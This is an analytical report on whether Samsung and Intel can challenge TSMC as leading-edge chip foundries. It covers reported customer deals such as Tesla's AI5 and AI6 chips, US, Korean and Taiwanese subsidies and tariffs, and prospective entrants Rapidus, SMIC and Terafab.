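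Samsung's version of Tesla's AI5 chip has yet to pass the hardest stage of production. In September, Design & Reuse's *Samsung Starts 2nm AI5 Chip Production for Tesla FSD and Optimus* relayed a claim from a Tesla news account on X that Samsung's new Taylor plant had begun making prototypes. A month later, Liang (2026) wrote in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* that the AI5 delivery schedule depended on whether the plant could reach competitive yields and steady output.

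AI6 is further off, after its reported six-month slip. Tesla was still designing it in June 2026, according to IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI6芯片有望创下单块晶圆可用算力的纪录* (2026), which used Tesla's target of nine months between chips to calculate a production date in the second half of 2028. The late 2027 date that has circulated for AI6 looks too early, because even if AI5 reaches volume production in mid-2027, a nine-month interval would put AI6 in the spring of 2028.

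Tesla's plans can also change. In November it renamed the chips SI5 and SI6, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding in 'Super Intelligence'*. By early December it had scrapped AI4.5, a chip planned for its cars, according to The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles, Leaving a Gap in Its Hardware*. Musk had said earlier in the year that AI5 would go first into Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots and its computing clusters, IT之家's *称三星已完成特斯拉AI5芯片流片，将采用2nm工艺在得州工厂量产* (2026) reported. Samsung's early volumes will therefore depend on how many robots and data-center systems Tesla builds.

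### Samsung's other customers

Nvidia is the most important company already buying AI chips from Samsung in volume, but its Groq-based chip uses an older node. The order has helped fill Samsung's older lines, but it gives no direct evidence about the company's 2-nanometer process.

Press reports about several other companies mix orders with negotiations. In June 2026 the Japanese business publication Nikkei Asia reported that Samsung had received orders from, or was in talks with, Google, Nvidia, Tesla, AMD and the Chinese carmaker BYD, according to TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand*. The article's headline counted Qualcomm as a new client, but Wang reported that Samsung and Qualcomm were still negotiating over 2-nanometer chips in September. AMD is also best counted as in talks until it or Samsung announces an order.

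It matters which chip a customer orders. Google, for example, designs its own AI accelerators, called TPUs. If Samsung made only a TPU's input/output die, which moves data in and out of the package, Google would still need another foundry for the compute die, which does most of the arithmetic. An input/output die also gains less from a new node because it has many analog circuits.

The most significant report for AI computing concerns Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In July, *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer, Looking to Reverse its Chip* (Zafar, 2026) said that Samsung had reportedly won a contract to make Anthropic's AI chips. A Design & Reuse headline repeated the claim in October: *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node*. An ASIC is a chip designed for one use. If Samsung makes the main compute die, this would be a leading-edge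 accelerator made outside TSMC. Samsung declines to comment on its customers, and no report of a tape-out has appeared.

Broadcom would be a valuable customer for Samsung because it designs AI chips for several large companies. *Samsung's Advantage Over TSMC As A Foundry Rival Expands Beyond The 2nm* (Sohail, 2026) reported in July that Samsung was winning multi-billion-dollar foundry agreements. But in October, Liang still described Broadcom's 2-nanometer orders as "potential" and linked them to Samsung's performance at Taylor.

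Samsung has a smaller but firmer order from Faraday, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for other companies. Chen (2026) reported in October that the order would extend Samsung's 2-nanometer business from mobile devices to cloud AI and high-performance computing (*Samsung secures Faraday 2nm ASIC order, broadening AI and HPC footprint*).

In late November, Korean press reports named Samsung as a possible second manufacturer of Amazon's Graviton 6 and Google's Axion 3. Both are server processors, which run ordinary software and coordinate accelerators. According to Voltgrid News' *Samsung 2nm Reportedly Eyed for Graviton 6, Axion 3 Orders From 2028* (2026), the original report cited unnamed industry sources and gave 2028 as the earliest date for volume orders. None of the three companies has confirmed talks. Even if Samsung wins orders, TSMC will probably make the first batches, and GUC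 is reportedly reserving some of its 3-nanometer supply for Axion 3.

Amazon and Google have good reason to look for more capacity. Voltgrid News cites a TrendForce forecast that AI servers will go from one processor for every eight accelerators to one for every one or two, a four- to eightfold increase in processors per accelerator. Nvidia could take 55 to 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2027, according to estimates in the same report.

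Some of the reporting rests on weak evidence. For example, the Korean report mentions that Amazon's chip unit uses design tools from Cadence, which also works closely with Samsung. This hardly makes a Samsung order more likely, because Cadence sells its tools to designers across the industry, including TSMC's customers.

Samsung's own results are better evidence. On October 29 it told investors that its new orders continued to center on 2-nanometer customers in high-performance computing, including major hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers. At least one cloud company has therefore probably gone beyond evaluation. Samsung did not name the companies, the chips or the volumes, so its statement doesn't confirm the reports about Amazon and Google.

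### Intel's customers on 18A-P and 14A

On November 18, Tan announced the unnamed 18A-P customer as the first for 18A, although Socionext, a Japanese chip designer, had said in August that it would use 18A-P to develop new chips. Intel did not explain the difference, according to *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan says Intel has signed its first outside 18A* (Stan, 2026). Socionext may have agreed only to develop a chip, while the new customer has also agreed to buy wafers.

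The order is unlikely to produce large volumes soon. Intel will begin running 18A-P in earnest in 2027, according to *인텔 "1.8나노급 18A-P 공정, 외부 고객사 확보"* (권, 2026). Tesla expects about a year between Samsung's AI5 tape-out and mass production. If the unnamed customer needs as long and has not yet taped out its chip, it won't have the chip in volume before the end of 2027. 박 reported that Intel plans to use 18A-P in its own products by the end of 2026. That should help Intel find faults before an outside design arrives.

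Apple is the best-known company that reports have linked to 18A-P. In June President Trump said on social media that Intel was working with Apple to make chips in the United States. In the same post he praised the government's 10 percent stake in Intel, which he valued at $60 billion (CBS News, *Intel shares leap after Trump says it's working with Apple to make*). Neither company confirmed a deal (James, 2026, *Trump says Apple has agreed to 'build' chips with Intel*).

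In July, *The Trump administration may have pushed Apple to make a chip-making deal* (Sellers, 2026) described a preliminary agreement for Intel to make processors such as the base M-series chips for Macs and iPads. *Apple's Plan to Use Intel for Chip Production Came After White House* (iClarified, 2026), also from July, relayed a report that the plan followed White House pressure during negotiations over semiconductor tariffs. Neither Apple nor Intel had commented by late November, and nothing public identifies Apple as the unnamed 18A-P customer.

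An Apple order would be important even if it excluded iPhone processors. Apple sells a lot of Macs and iPads, was an early customer for TSMC's N2, and would notice quickly if Intel's chips used more power. But if tariffs led Apple to choose Intel, the order would be weaker evidence that it considers 18A-P as good as TSMC's process.

Intel's next node, 14A, has attracted wider interest but weaker commitment. In September the investment bank Piper Sandler listed Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm as evaluating the process, according to TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly*. None had announced a commitment. Tesla's position is unclear, because Rooprai had described it as a 14A customer in July. Tesla is also working with Intel on Terafab, a chip-manufacturing project, so it may have agreed to cooperate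 on 14A without ordering a particular chip.

Piper Sandler thought Intel needed a customer large enough to justify building capacity by early 2027 if it was to meet its planned 2028 production ramp. Piper Sandler also estimated that the tools for a 14A fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month would cost about $10 billion. At the Samsung wafer prices used above, an order the size of Tesla's contract minimum would fill roughly half of such a fab.

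Under an agreement with Intel announced on the same day as the 18A-P order, Microsoft will use Intel's EMIB packaging for chips it designs for its Azure cloud service and will buy Intel's Xeon server processors for several years. Rojas reports that the companies did not say which chip would use EMIB, when or at what price. The Xeon purchases may help fill Intel's fabs, but they are sales of Intel's own products.

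### What the deals would change

The table ranks the deals by the furthest stage that a company has announced or the press has reported.

| Customer and product | Maker and process | Date of evidence | Furthest stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Groq-based AI chip | Samsung, 4 nm | August 2026 | Volume production | SamMobile |
| Tesla AI4 | Samsung, older node | July 2025 | Volume production | SiliconANGLE |
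| Tesla AI5 | Samsung, 2 nm | July–September 2026 | Tape-out; prototypes reported | Nam; Design & Reuse |
| Tesla AI6 | Samsung, 2 nm expected | July 2025 | Signed contract | Fortune |
| Unnamed customer | Intel, 18A-P | November 2026 | Signed contract | Stan |
| Microsoft, Azure chips | Intel, EMIB packaging only | November 2026 | Signed contract | Rojas |
| Faraday, cloud AI and computing chip | Samsung, 2 nm | October 2026 | Order reported | Chen |
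| Anthropic, AI chip | Samsung, 2 nm | July–October 2026 | Contract reported, unconfirmed | Zafar; Design & Reuse |
| Apple, base M-series | Intel, 18A-P reported | June–November 2026 | Preliminary agreement reported, unconfirmed | Sellers; Stan |
| Socionext, new chips | Intel, 18A-P | August 2026 | Development announced | Stan |
| Broadcom, chip unknown | Samsung, 2 nm | October 2026 | Potential order | Liang |
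| Qualcomm, chip unknown | Samsung, 2 nm | September 2026 | Talks | Wang |
| Amazon Graviton 6, Google Axion 3 | Samsung, 2 nm reported | November 2026 | Possible second source, unconfirmed | Voltgrid News |
| Google, AMD and BYD, chips unknown | Samsung, node unknown | June 2026 | Orders or talks | TechSpot |
| Eight American companies | Intel, 14A | September 2026 | Evaluation | TechSpot |

No outside customer in the table has placed a repeat order at the leading edge, and none has reached volume production on a 2-nanometer-class process.

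These deals affect whether TSMC is the *sole foundry supplier*. The claim that it is the *sole producer* is already false. AI5 is the most likely to disprove the sole-supplier claim first, if Taylor can produce it in volume in 2027. Apple's base M-series chips or the two cloud companies' server processors could also disprove it, since both would be outside customers' products with large markets.

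Samsung would not meet the test of two successive nodes even if it made Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips successfully. AI5 will use Samsung's 2-nanometer generation, and AI6 probably will too. Tesla's contract runs long enough to include a chip on Samsung's 1.4-nanometer process, which Samsung plans for 2029, but neither company has announced one.

Orders with Samsung or Intel for server processors, phone chips and supporting dies do not contradict the claim that TSMC is the *sole supplier of AI accelerators*. They could even strengthen TSMC's position in accelerators. If Amazon and Google moved some of their server processors to Samsung, TSMC could use the freed wafers to make more accelerators. An Anthropic compute die made by Samsung would contradict the claim at the leading edge, but the Groq-based chip does not because it is made on an older node. AI5 is a borderline case because Tesla plans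 to use it in computing clusters as well as robots.

### Confidence or overflow?

Most of the reported interest seems to come from customers who can't get enough capacity at TSMC. Amazon and Google are reportedly interested in Samsung as a second source because of the shortage. Companies that can get TSMC wafers mostly still choose them for their most important chips. Nvidia keeps its main accelerators at TSMC, and Apple used N2 for its latest phone processor. According to a September headline listed by Design & Reuse, MediaTek chose an improved N2 for its next flagship phone chip.

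Tesla's choice of Samsung for AI6 is the best evidence of confidence in Samsung. Tesla signed the contract a year before TSMC's lead times were reported to exceed twelve months, and it has announced no TSMC version. Its vice president for supply chain said in July 2026 that Samsung's fabs would do much of the work on future projects, according to 황. But Tesla got unusual terms. Musk said Samsung had agreed to let Tesla help improve the fab's efficiency and that he would walk the production line himself. He also noted that the plant was near his home. Few customers could expect or would want such an arrangement, so Tesla's choice is weaker evidence of how others judge Samsung.

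The reasons for interest in Intel are more mixed. Piper Sandler gave three for 14A: better technical results, tight capacity at TSMC and a wish for more manufacturing outside Taiwan. Only the first reflects confidence in the process. Demand for manufacturing outside Taiwan could outlast the capacity shortage, but TSMC can meet part of it from Arizona. Political pressure, the reported motive in Apple's case, could ease with a tariff agreement or a new administration.

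A customer that orders from Samsung or Intel because TSMC is short of capacity can still become a lasting customer. Once it has paid to adapt its design and licensed the circuit blocks, bringing its next chip to the same foundry costs less. Growing sales at Samsung and Intel during the shortage could therefore reflect either temporary overflow or lasting relationships.

A repeat order placed when TSMC has wafers to spare would show whether a customer prefers Samsung or Intel or is using them only because TSMC is short of capacity. The clearest evidence would be a customer choosing Samsung's or Intel's next node for its next-generation main chip when TSMC could supply everything it needs. That choice could come around 2028, once TSMC has opened its new 3-nanometer fabs. A repeat order from Tesla would be weaker evidence, because Tesla has promised Samsung at least $16.5 billion and may stay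 to use up what it has to pay for anyway. Orders for the successors to Graviton 6 and Axion 3 would be more informative, if Samsung first wins the orders for those two chips.

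## Government backing in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan

The U.S. government owns shares in Intel, helps pay for Samsung's fab in Texas and TSMC's fabs in Arizona, and uses tariffs to push companies toward American factories. South Korea gives its chipmakers tax credits, and Taiwan limits the technology that TSMC may take abroad. This support makes it unlikely that Intel or Samsung will go out of business. It does much less to ensure that either will make leading-edge chips for other companies, and parts of American policy strengthen TSMC.

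### How Intel's grants became shares

The CHIPS Act, a U.S. law of 2022, offered grants and tax credits to companies that build chip factories in the United States. Intel had received $2.2 billion of its grants by August 2025, according to TipRanks. On August 22 the Commerce Department agreed to pay Intel another $8.9 billion that it had already awarded, but now in exchange for shares. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) gives the terms:

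| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grants | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 | August 27, 2025 |
| Secure Enclave program | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million | $20.00 | As Intel does the work |
| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 | |

Under the Secure Enclave program, the government pays Intel to make chips for the Defense Department. Intel put the shares tied to this program in escrow, and the government receives them as it pays. If the program ends before the government has paid in full, the government gets half of the remaining shares without further payment and Intel cancels the rest. A paper loss of $13.6 billion on the escrowed shares made up most of Intel's $15.1 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 (Intel).

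Intel (2025) put the government's stake at 9.9 percent. The government also dropped most of the conditions on the original grants. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the deal's completion, the company no longer has to meet construction milestones, share profits from successful projects or follow the grant's workforce policies. It still cannot spend the money on dividends, share buybacks or factories abroad, and it still faces limits on expanding in certain countries. None of these restrictions obliges Intel to build a particular fab, develop another node or serve outside customers. The money came with "no meaningful strings attached", according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), though that description overlooks the remaining restrictions.

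The deal was also less generous to Intel than the grants it replaced. President Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion on the day of the announcement, so Intel gave up more in stock than it received in cash. In return, Intel got most of the money at once and kept any future profits from the projects.

Court documents suggest that Intel had little choice. According to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's chief financial officer not to think of the offer as a negotiation and said that refusing would have unpredictable consequences. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive. The documents come from a lawsuit by Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder who calls the deal extortion. He sued in March, and the case moved to federal court in April (Bloomberg Law, *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal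 Court*, 2026). Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate payment. A judge will hear the case on December 10.

The US government's stake in Intel reached about $61 billion on June 22, 2026, and had fallen to about $24 billion by November 6, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026). The government still held 433.3 million shares, but Intel had issued so many new ones that this was only about 8 percent of the company. Since late August 2026, the government has been free to sell the shares it has received, through offerings to a broad group of investors.

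### The warrants on Intel's foundry

The government also received warrants to buy 240.5 million more Intel shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51 percent, and they expire in August 2030.

Exercising the warrants at the early November share price of about $55 would earn the government roughly $8.5 billion at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. At the June peak, it would have earned about $29 billion. Selling control of the foundry therefore becomes more expensive as Intel's share price rises. Intel can still sell up to 49 percent of the foundry to raise money.

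The warrants keep the foundry attached to Intel's processor business, whose profits cover the foundry's losses. That link also gives some potential customers a reason to stay away, because companies such as AMD compete with Intel in processors and might prefer an independent foundry. As the filing describes them, the warrants penalize only a loss of ownership, so Intel could stop developing new nodes and keep its existing fabs without giving the government the right to buy any shares.

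### Samsung's support in Texas and South Korea

The Commerce Department first offered Samsung up to $6.4 billion for its fabs in Texas. It lowered the maximum to $4.745 billion when Samsung reduced its plans, and the state added about $250 million in September 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that the federal award supports more than $37 billion of investment, so it covers at most 13 percent of the cost.

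The grant didn't keep the project on schedule. Construction at Taylor stalled through 2024 and into 2025, which press reports at the time attributed to a lack of committed customers and poor yields. Samsung signed its contract with Tesla in July 2025 and held a ceremony for the arrival of equipment in April 2026. It plans trial production by the end of 2026 and full mass production in 2027, on an improved 2-nanometer process called SF2P+. It aims to produce about 50,000 wafers a month, roughly five times what Tesla's contract minimum would buy.

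South Korea's main support is a tax credit for investment in chip factories, which it raised from 15 to 20 percent for large companies in early 2025. The credit is worth a great deal to Samsung, but much of the benefit goes to memory. Samsung has revived construction of a fab at Pyeongtaek because of demand for AI memory, and Tom's Hardware gives the reported investment as nearly 90 trillion won. If all of that qualified, the credit would be about 18 trillion won ($13 billion), nearly three times the American award. Samsung could claim the same 20 percent on a new foundry line in Korea, so the credit gives it no reason to choose foundry over memory.

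### TSMC in Arizona

In November 2024, the US Commerce Department finalized an award to TSMC of up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans. At the time, TSMC planned to invest about $65 billion in Arizona, so the grants covered about a tenth of the investment. TSMC raised the planned investment to $165 billion in March 2025 and to $265 billion in July 2026. The same grants now cover 2.5 percent of it, so they are unlikely to be the reason for the expansion.

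Demand is a better explanation for TSMC's latest $100 billion investment, which the company attributed to the needs of its leading American customers. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said the money would pay for "probably" four or more additional fabs, counting packaging plants. The timetable will depend on the market. An American tax credit may also have affected the timing. Since the start of 2026 it has covered 35 percent of qualifying spending on chip factories, but only for projects that begin construction by the end of that year.

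| Arizona fab | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm class | Original target: end of the decade |
| Further fabs | 2 nm and below | No dates |

The second fab will begin production almost five years after TSMC started making 3-nanometer chips in Taiwan. In October, Wei confirmed that TSMC was also considering sites outside Arizona and had sent a team to Texas, according to 张. TSMC has not committed to building a fab in Texas, where Samsung has its Taylor plant.

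Making chips abroad costs TSMC more than it receives in American grants. The company expects its overseas fabs, which include those in Japan and Germany as well as the United States, to reduce its gross margin by close to 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in the next several years. On its 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, 3 to 4 points would be $5.3 billion to $7 billion a year, roughly the size of the whole American grant.

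### Taiwan's rule on exporting technology

Taiwan owns a small part of TSMC through a government fund and gives chipmakers tax credits for research and equipment. Its most important policy for this question limits which processes TSMC can use overseas. Companies need government approval for sensitive investments abroad, and officials have long required TSMC to keep its newest process in Taiwan. Overseas fabs previously had to be at least one generation behind. In late 2025 officials described a stricter standard, "N-2", which requires them to be two generations behind.

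How strict this is depends on what counts as a generation. When the second Arizona fab opens in 2027, TSMC will be making 2-nanometer chips in volume in Taiwan, and its next full node, A14, will be a year away. The Arizona fab would be one generation behind if the government counted only full nodes in volume production, and two behind if it also counted A16 as a separate generation or included nodes still in development. TSMC is already installing machines in the fab, so it evidently expects no obstacle.

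The rule matters more for the next Arizona fabs. On the strictest count, TSMC couldn't make 2-nanometer chips in Arizona until it was mass-producing the node after A14 in Taiwan. That would leave Intel and Samsung as the only companies making 2-nanometer-class chips in the United States for the rest of the decade. A looser count would let TSMC compete with them there sooner. On either count, TSMC will run its newest process only in Taiwan for the first years, so the Arizona fabs won't protect customers' supply of the most advanced chips against an earthquake or blockade.

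### Tariffs and exemptions

A tariff on imported chips could make chips from Samsung's Texas fab and Intel's American fabs cheaper than those from TSMC's Taiwanese fabs, but so far it has rarely done so for AI chips. In January 2026 the United States imposed a 25 percent duty on a narrow range of advanced logic chips under Section 232, a law on imports that threaten national security. The duty exempts chips for American data centers. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that, as a result, importers brought in $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of the year largely without paying the duty.

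The exemption may not last. A government review that could end it was due on July 1, but the government had not published the review by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has also said he wants a broad chip tariff that exempts companies that commit to American manufacturing (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

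Other American tariffs have mostly spared chips:

- The "reciprocal" tariffs of 2025 lost their legal basis, as TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026) explained, and the government turned to Section 301, a law on unfair trade practices.
- In July 2026 it used that law to put duties of 10 to 12.5 percent on goods from 60 economies, on the grounds that they did too little against forced labor (Hsiao (2026), in *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs*). Certain Taiwanese goods pay 10 percent, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026). TechNews quoted analysts who expected little effect on advanced chips.
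- A second Section 301 action, against excess production, leaves out chips because Section 232 already covers them, wrote 안 (2026), in *[美 과잉생산 관세]반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져…부담은 비(非)232조 품목으로*. The proposed rate for Taiwan is up to 15 percent, with an alternative of up to 25 percent, and a hearing will follow in January 2027 (三立新聞網's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記*).
- A 15 percent duty on polysilicon, the raw material for wafers, was due to start on December 4, 2026. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff*, reported that chip companies with American investments could get exemptions.

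The most valuable exemption for TSMC comes from a trade agreement that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026. Taiwanese companies promised $250 billion of direct investment in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit guarantees. In return, a Taiwanese company building an American chip fab can import 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. Once the fab is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. If TSMC were building a fab for 30,000 wafers a month, it could import the equivalent of 75,000 a month during construction and 45,000 afterward. To keep the larger allowance, it would have to start another fab.

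In the earlier examples, each working phone-sized chip cost $67 from TSMC and $60 from Samsung, and moving the design to Samsung cost $200 million. With a 25 percent duty on chips from Taiwan and none on chips from Taylor, the TSMC chip would cost about $84, and the customer would recover the cost of moving after about 8 million chips instead of 29 million. But if TSMC's chips were exempt because of its Arizona fabs, the tariff would give the customer no reason to switch.

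Exemptions based on American investment therefore reward TSMC for moving some production to the United States, which reduces dependence on Taiwan but not on TSMC. A tariff would favor Intel and Samsung only if TSMC's imports exceeded its allowance or the exemption were limited to American-made chips. Uncertainty about future tariffs may help them a little in the meantime, because a customer that places some orders with a second American fab is better protected if the rules change.

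### The public sums and TSMC's budget

TSMC's 2026 capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion is far larger than the American grants and share purchases for the three companies combined.

| Company | Public money | Form | Share of TSMC's 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $11.1 billion | $2.2 billion in grants, $8.9 billion for shares | 18% |
| Samsung | Up to $5.0 billion | Federal and Texas grants | 8% |
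| TSMC | Up to $6.6 billion | Grants, not counting loans | 11% |
| Total | Up to $22.7 billion | | 37% |

Everything the US government has given or promised Intel would cover about nine weeks of TSMC's spending. The $5.7 billion Intel received in August 2025 is less than its foundry lost in the first nine months of 2026. Direct support has since shrunk, with Intel's cash from government incentives for capital projects falling to $167 million in the first half of 2026 from $964 million a year earlier.

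The 35 percent tax credit could be much larger than the grants. On the hypothetical $25 billion fab described earlier, it would be worth $8.75 billion. The next table shows what share of that fab's capacity the owner would have to sell to break even, assuming that each subsidy reduces the purchase price and that other costs are still $7,000 per wafer. The 13 percent grant is in line with Samsung's award.

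| Support | Wafers sold at $21,000 | Wafers sold at $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 36% |
| 13% grant | 52% | 32% |
| 35% tax credit | 39% | 24% |
| Both | 31% | 19% |

The credit helps a challenger with lower prices more than it helps TSMC, because the fab's purchase price is a larger share of the challenger's revenue. With both subsidies, Samsung could break even with the fab less than one-third full. Tesla's minimum order wouldn't fill even that much of it, so subsidies covering nearly half the purchase price wouldn't remove the need for a second large customer. The example leaves out the cost of process development, which these subsidies do little to cover.

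### Would the government let Intel fail?

One argument for expecting a lasting second supplier is that the United States will not allow Intel to fail. Intel makes chips for the Defense Department and is the only American company that develops leading-edge manufacturing processes. The government would also lose money on its Intel shares and face political embarrassment if the company collapsed.

The government can also help Intel find customers. In the August 2025 talks, the Commerce Department's lawyer told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers, according to Stan. If the reported White House pressure on Apple leads to an order, it could help the foundry more than the $5.7 billion, because the foundry would gain production volume, revenue and experience making another company's design.

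The stake may also have reassured investors. Nvidia agreed to buy Intel shares the month after the government did, and in August 2026 Intel raised $23 billion from investors at more than four times the price the government paid. Strong demand for server processors explains part of the rise in Intel's share price, so it is impossible to know how much the government's involvement added.

These are good reasons to expect a rescue if Intel ran out of money, but weaker reasons to expect it to remain a leading-edge foundry. Intel could give up on later nodes, make its own processors on 18A for years and buy more advanced chips from TSMC. It would still be solvent and supply the Defense Department, but TSMC might have no American competitor at the leading edge.

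The 2025 agreement does little to prevent this outcome. Intel had warned a month earlier that it might abandon 14A, yet the government did not require Intel to continue it. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it can't normally use its shares to force a decision. Intel committed to 14A in July 2026 after a surge in demand for its server processors, which is a more plausible cause than the government's stake.

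A large rescue would also need new money, because under the agreement the government owes Intel nothing more from its main CHIPS grant once it has paid the $5.7 billion. Intel warns in its filing that future payments depend on funding from Congress and that courts or a later administration could challenge the deal. The next presidential term begins in January 2029, just after Intel plans to start 14A production, so a new administration might have to decide whether to support a node that is still losing money.

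### Can subsidies make a foundry competitive?

Skeptics argue that subsidies can keep a chipmaker in business without making customers want its chips. At Samsung's Taylor fab, for example, construction stalled when the company had no committed customer, despite a promise of up to $6.4 billion in subsidies. The project recovered after Tesla signed a contract. Subsidies also do not directly help a company with yield problems.

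Taiwan's government provided about half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987, and TSMC became the most successful foundry in the world. It sold only to outside customers from the beginning, so it had to satisfy them to survive. Intel can survive on its own processors, and Samsung on memory. Government money with no conditions about foundry work lets both companies put those other businesses first.

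Conditions could change that. At the illustrative $27,000 for an 18A wafer, $5.7 billion would have bought about 211,000 wafers, or 17,600 a month for a year. The government doesn't need nearly that many chips, but it could have paid part of outside companies' costs of moving designs to Intel. This would have directly addressed the problem that keeps customers at TSMC, but it would have been risky in 2025, when 18A yields were still too low for good margins.

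State ownership also carries risks for Intel. The company made 76 percent of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, and it warned in its filing that the government's stake could subject it to restrictions under other countries' subsidy laws. It also warned that other governments might now ask for shares instead of giving grants.

TSMC's expansion in Arizona weakens the political case for supporting Intel. If the main aim is to have chips made on American soil, TSMC can do much of that with better-established processes and largely its own money. An American customer worried about Taiwan can order from TSMC's Arizona fabs without redesigning its chip for another foundry. Each new Arizona fab therefore takes away some customers who might otherwise have chosen Intel or Samsung's Taylor fab for production outside Taiwan.

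Intel would still offer protection against problems at TSMC itself, such as high prices or a failed node. It also does its research in the United States, while TSMC develops its new processes in Taiwan. Taiwan's technology rule makes Intel's domestic research more valuable by delaying TSMC's newest nodes in Arizona. If Taiwan relaxed the rule, American customers would get advanced chips at home sooner, but Intel would lose one of its best arguments for further public support.

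## Possible new suppliers: Rapidus, SMIC and Terafab

Even if Samsung and Intel stopped selling leading-edge chips to other companies, TSMC might not be the only supplier. Rapidus, a Japanese startup, plans to make 2-nanometer chips from late 2027. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes China's most advanced processors, including Huawei's. Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla want to build a chip complex in Texas called Terafab. Only Rapidus has a realistic chance of selling 2-nanometer chips to customers around the world before 2030, and its volumes will probably be small.

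| | Rapidus | SMIC and Huawei | Terafab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 2-nanometer license from IBM | SMIC's own 7-nanometer class | Undecided; Intel takes part, TSMC is in talks |
| Money | About $15 billion from the Japanese government | SMIC's profits and state support | About $16.8 billion from SpaceX and Tesla for the first phase |
| Lithography | EUV machines running | Older machines without EUV | Supply uncertain |
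| Customers | 60 potential, none committed to volume in July 2026 | Almost all Chinese | Tesla and SpaceX |
| Volume | Pilot line only | Too little for Chinese demand | None |
| Planned date | Late 2027 to early 2028; AI chips later | No public date for 3 or 2 nanometers | Late 2028 |

### How long a new process takes

In July 2026 TSMC said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a technology such as A14, build the capacity and ramp it up. N2 fits that range, as TSMC began work on it in 2019 and reached volume production in late 2025. At that pace, a company that started in December 2026 would reach volume production between late 2031 and late 2033. To do so by the end of 2029, it would have had to start between 2022 and 2024.

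Wei has an interest in discouraging newcomers. In April he was already warning that there are no shortcuts, a remark that *TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026) took as a reply to Terafab. The estimate could be too long for a newcomer, which knows from the start that gate-all-around transistors work and can buy machines that others have already debugged. But it could also be too short, because it describes a company whose engineers have just finished the previous node, while a startup has to hire and train its engineers first.

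### Rapidus

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in 2022. It licensed its process from IBM, which had shown a 2-nanometer test chip in 2021 but had sold its own fabs in 2015. The process therefore had no record of volume production, and Rapidus has to make a laboratory process work on thousands of wafers.

The Japanese government has provided Rapidus with about $15 billion, according to a Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). That is more than the United States has given or promised Intel, but only about a quarter of TSMC's capital budget for 2026. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Japan's economy minister said in October that the government would keep supporting Rapidus until it could support itself financially.

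Rapidus started its pilot line in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido, in April 2025 and had working 2-nanometer transistors by July. On paper, its process is competitive with TSMC's N2 in density. The TrendForce report put Rapidus at 237 million transistors per square millimeter and N2 at 236 million.

Memory has been much harder. Each SRAM cell needs six closely matched transistors, so a process can produce good single transistors and still fail to make usable memory. Press reports in November 2026 said Rapidus had missed a summer milestone for working SRAM cells. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, saw this as a threat to the 2027 production date. The reports appeared 11 months before Rapidus's earliest start date. By the same stage, TSMC's N2 was already yielding well on a large SRAM array. Rapidus would not discuss the reports,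 calling its research confidential, and repeated its production target, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026).

Three weeks later, on December 3, Rapidus kept the target only for standard chips, for products such as cars and robots. It said it would start producing these between October 2027 and March 2028. High-performance chips for AI data centers are planned for the fiscal year that begins in April 2028, or later. A spokesperson said AI had led potential customers to ask for more demanding specifications. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why Rapidus missed its SRAM milestone.

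Even the new dates look early. Faisal reports that Rapidus expects to deliver the standard design kit in early 2027 and the high-performance one around 2028. If a customer needs a year to design an AI chip and another year to get from tape-out to mass production, as Tesla expects at Samsung, volume production would start in early 2029 with the standard kit and in about 2030 with the high-performance one. Customers can save some time by starting with preliminary kits, but they risk having to redo work when the design rules change.

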